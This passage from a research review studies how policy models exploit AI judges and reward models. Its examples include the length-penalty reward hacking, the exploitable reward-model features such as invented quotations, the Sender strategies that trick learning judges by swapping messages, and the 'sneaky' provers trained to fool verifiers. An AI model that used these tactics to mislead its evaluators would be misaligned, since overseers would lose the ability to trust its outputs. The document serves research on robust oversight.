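The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but at 8 points the policy got 15 percentage points fewer trivia questions right. A developer who tracked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this loss, which did not occur in training without the penalty. The four runs evidently varied, since the 95% interval for the 41% figure is 29% to 52%.

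The evidence that the policy shifted from length to confidence is weaker. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew mostly because accuracy fell. The researchers argue that a length penalty discourages hedges, which already lower the reward model's score, but they did not measure whether confidence earned more reward after the penalty. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

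The reward model also had other exploitable flaws. The paper cites an independent audit in which the same model rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that a stronger judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

A second experiment compared two published corrections for length. Calibration, by Huang and colleagues, subtracts the typical score for answers of each length. Projection is by Fein and colleagues, and two people who worked on it, Fein and Lamparth, also co-wrote this comparison. Each of five reward models picked the best of 64 answers to the same question. The table shows the correlation between score and length among answers to the same question, and how often the corrected model's pick beat the original model's after an adjustment for length.

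| Reward model | Correlation: original | Calibrated | Projected | Win rate: calibrated | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

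Calibration cut the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 when the researchers pooled answers to different questions. But a reward model that picks the best answer compares only answers to the same question, and in those comparisons the correlation became stronger for three of the five models. Projection did better overall, though it made the Allen Institute's model worse. Most of the win rates are within two points of 50%, so the main finding is that the pooled test is a poor guide to how a method affects same-question comparisons.

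The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with the evidence needed to confirm that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. They recommend training or selecting with the corrected model, starting from at least two different policies, and then measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

They also recommend reporting the spread of the scores. Halving every score has the same effect on training as doubling β, which in the earlier example lowered the share of answers in a favoured style from 60% to 11%. A correction that only shrank all the scores could therefore seem to have removed a bias.

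### Receivers that learn from their mistakes

A frozen judge fails because it keeps using outdated rates, which retraining updates. Economic theory gives a rough idea of how much retraining can help.

Small errors matter little if the Receiver roughly knows what the Sender is doing. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) starts from the prosecutor's example, with a prior of 0.3, and lets the Receiver choose any verdict that is nearly as good as the best one. Suppose a right verdict is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and the Receiver may fall short of the best expected value by up to 0.1. The Receiver could then approve at any belief above 0.45, in which case the Sender can win approval for 67% of answers. It could also refuse until its belief exceeds 0.55, which lowers the Sender's maximum to just under 55%. Against a perfect reasoner, the maximum is 60%.

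*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies a Receiver that need not know the prior or the Sender's signal and instead learns from the results of past rounds. The Sender no longer commits to a signal and may know exactly how the Receiver learns.

A judge could keep a running total for strong justifications, adding 1 when it approves a correct answer, subtracting 1 when it approves a wrong one, and approving as long as the total is positive. Over 1,000 answers, the Sender could attach strong justifications only to the correct ones among the first 571, which wins 171 approvals and raises the total to 171. If it then attaches them to every answer, the total falls by 0.4 per answer on average, so the judge approves all of the remaining 429. The Sender gets 600 approvals, half of them for wrong answers, which is the same result as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's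 model.

Lin and Chen's results explain why the numbers match. A Receiver's regret is how much more it would have earned if it had chosen the best fixed response to each message and used it in every round. If average regret falls towards zero, a Sender that repeats the same signal gets almost as much as it would if it could commit. The objection that real Senders cannot commit is therefore weaker when the Receiver learns.

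A Sender can sometimes do better than the commitment result against a Receiver with low regret. It cannot do much better, even by changing its behaviour over time, if the Receiver has low swap regret. This stronger condition means that the Receiver would have gained little by revising its choices according to a rule such as "whenever I chose X after this message, I should have chosen Y".

Lin and Chen give an example of what can go wrong without it. Two states, A and B, are equally likely, and the Receiver can bet on either or play safe and earn 0. A correct bet on B earns 1, a correct bet on A earns a tiny amount, and a wrong bet loses 1. The Sender earns 2 when the Receiver plays safe in state B and loses 2 when it plays safe in state A. In the proof, all other outcomes that arise count as 0 for the Sender. Against a perfect reasoner, the Sender could not average more than 0.

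For the first half of the rounds, the Sender sends message 1 in state A and message 2 in state B, and the Receiver learns to bet accordingly. The Sender then swaps the messages. After message 1, losses soon cancel the Receiver's tiny gains from betting on A, and it switches to playing safe. It does not bet on B, because its record for message 1 still contains more A rounds than B rounds. The state is now always B when message 1 arrives, so the Sender earns 2 in almost a quarter of all rounds, or about 0.5 per round. A Receiver with low swap regret would have noticed that betting on B was better in nearly every round when it played safe.

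This trick works only if the judge has at least three possible responses. If a judge can only approve or reject, and learns separately about each kind of justification, low regret also guarantees low swap regret. A judge that gives graded scores lacks that guarantee unless its learning method provides it.

The theory is demanding because the Receiver needs many rounds and feedback on whether its verdicts were right. With known methods, average regret shrinks roughly as the square root of (verdicts × kinds of message) / rounds. With two verdicts and 100 kinds of justification, it takes 20,000 rounds to bring this figure down to 0.1. Written justifications vary endlessly, so a judge has to generalise between them, which the theory does not cover. Even perfect learning only restores the 60% ceiling, where half of all approvals are false.

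### Training the Sender and the Receiver together

Retraining can also change the Sender. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school arithmetic problems that a smaller model, the verifier, could check. Both came from the GPT-4 family. Each round had two steps:

1. They trained a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions by the original prover and by provers from earlier rounds.
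2. They trained the prover in two roles. The "helpful" role earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" role for wrong ones that did.

The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers attacked them with newly trained sneaky provers and counted the training steps before an attack worked. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier pretrained with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until four rounds later. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a similar model can predict its mistakes more easily.

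The training data mattered as much as the repetition. When the reward prioritized playing the assigned role over convincing the verifier, the verifier did not steadily improve. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that solutions written in the two roles had developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the arithmetic.

People, given 45 seconds per solution, also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately and faster as the rounds went on. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's work, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved 80% but wrote solutions that people found hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

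In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. They trained the solver only to get answers right. The translator rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier without changing the answer. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it argues for wrong answers, so the verifier still trains against misleading text.

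| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and its sneaky version needed more steps to find convincing errors in the second round than in the first. Kim and Lee note that the ordinary prover may have scored low partly because it could not reason before writing its proof, so the comparison may exaggerate the translator's advantage. They used Llama 2 and Qwen2 models, which are now old, and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator also repeats the solver's mistakes, so 43% of its answers were wrong.

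Both methods need problems with known answers. A verifier trained on these might also resist misleading text on problems where nobody can check the answer, but neither experiment tested this.

### Hearing the other side

An opponent can show what the Sender left out. In the case with two qualities, suppose the Receiver approves unless the opponent proves that the total is below 1. The Sender shows the higher quality, the opponent shows the lower one whenever the request is unjustified, and errors fall from 1/6 of cases to none. This requires an opponent that knows both qualities, wants the request to fail, and can prove what it claims.

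Khan and colleagues' test partly met those conditions, since both debaters had the story and could supply verified quotations. The language model judge did much better after a debate than after hearing one advocate. Kirchner and colleagues mention mixed results from other studies with people. In one, debate did not help judges who had little time. A debate also requires a second Sender and more reading, and when neither side can prove anything, the judge may reward the better writer.

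### The remedies on one example

For the programming case, the table shows how many verdicts out of 100 are correct when the Sender behaves as in the training data and when it attaches a strong justification to everything.

| Change to the judge | Sender as in the training data | Sender justifies everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 30 |
| Hide the justification, or require a belief above 0.63 | 70 | 70 |
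| Remove the bonus for strong justifications | 70 | 70, or 30 if the Sender finds another bonus |
| Retrain after the Sender has changed | 80 | 70 |
| Check claims and catch 78% of wrong answers | 91 | 85 |

The "other bonus" is a feature that was rare in the training data but would also raise the odds fourfold. The last row assumes that the check never rejects a correct answer. An opponent who refuted the same share of wrong answers as the check catches would produce the same figures. If the check caught only half of the wrong answers and the Sender justified every answer, approving all those that passed would give 65 right verdicts, fewer than rejecting every answer unread.

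Hiding, thresholds, bias removal and retraining change how the judge reads the text. Against a Sender that justifies everything, none of them does better than 70, because the text no longer contains any information about which answers are correct. Checks and opponents add information, so they can do better.

Checks can also show when to retrain the judge. Suppose a developer fully checks 20 randomly chosen answers with strong justifications and retrains if eight or fewer are correct. When the Sender behaves as in the training data, 63% of such answers are correct, and the developer retrains unnecessarily about 3% of the time. If the Sender starts justifying everything, only 30% are correct, and the test detects the change 89% of the time.
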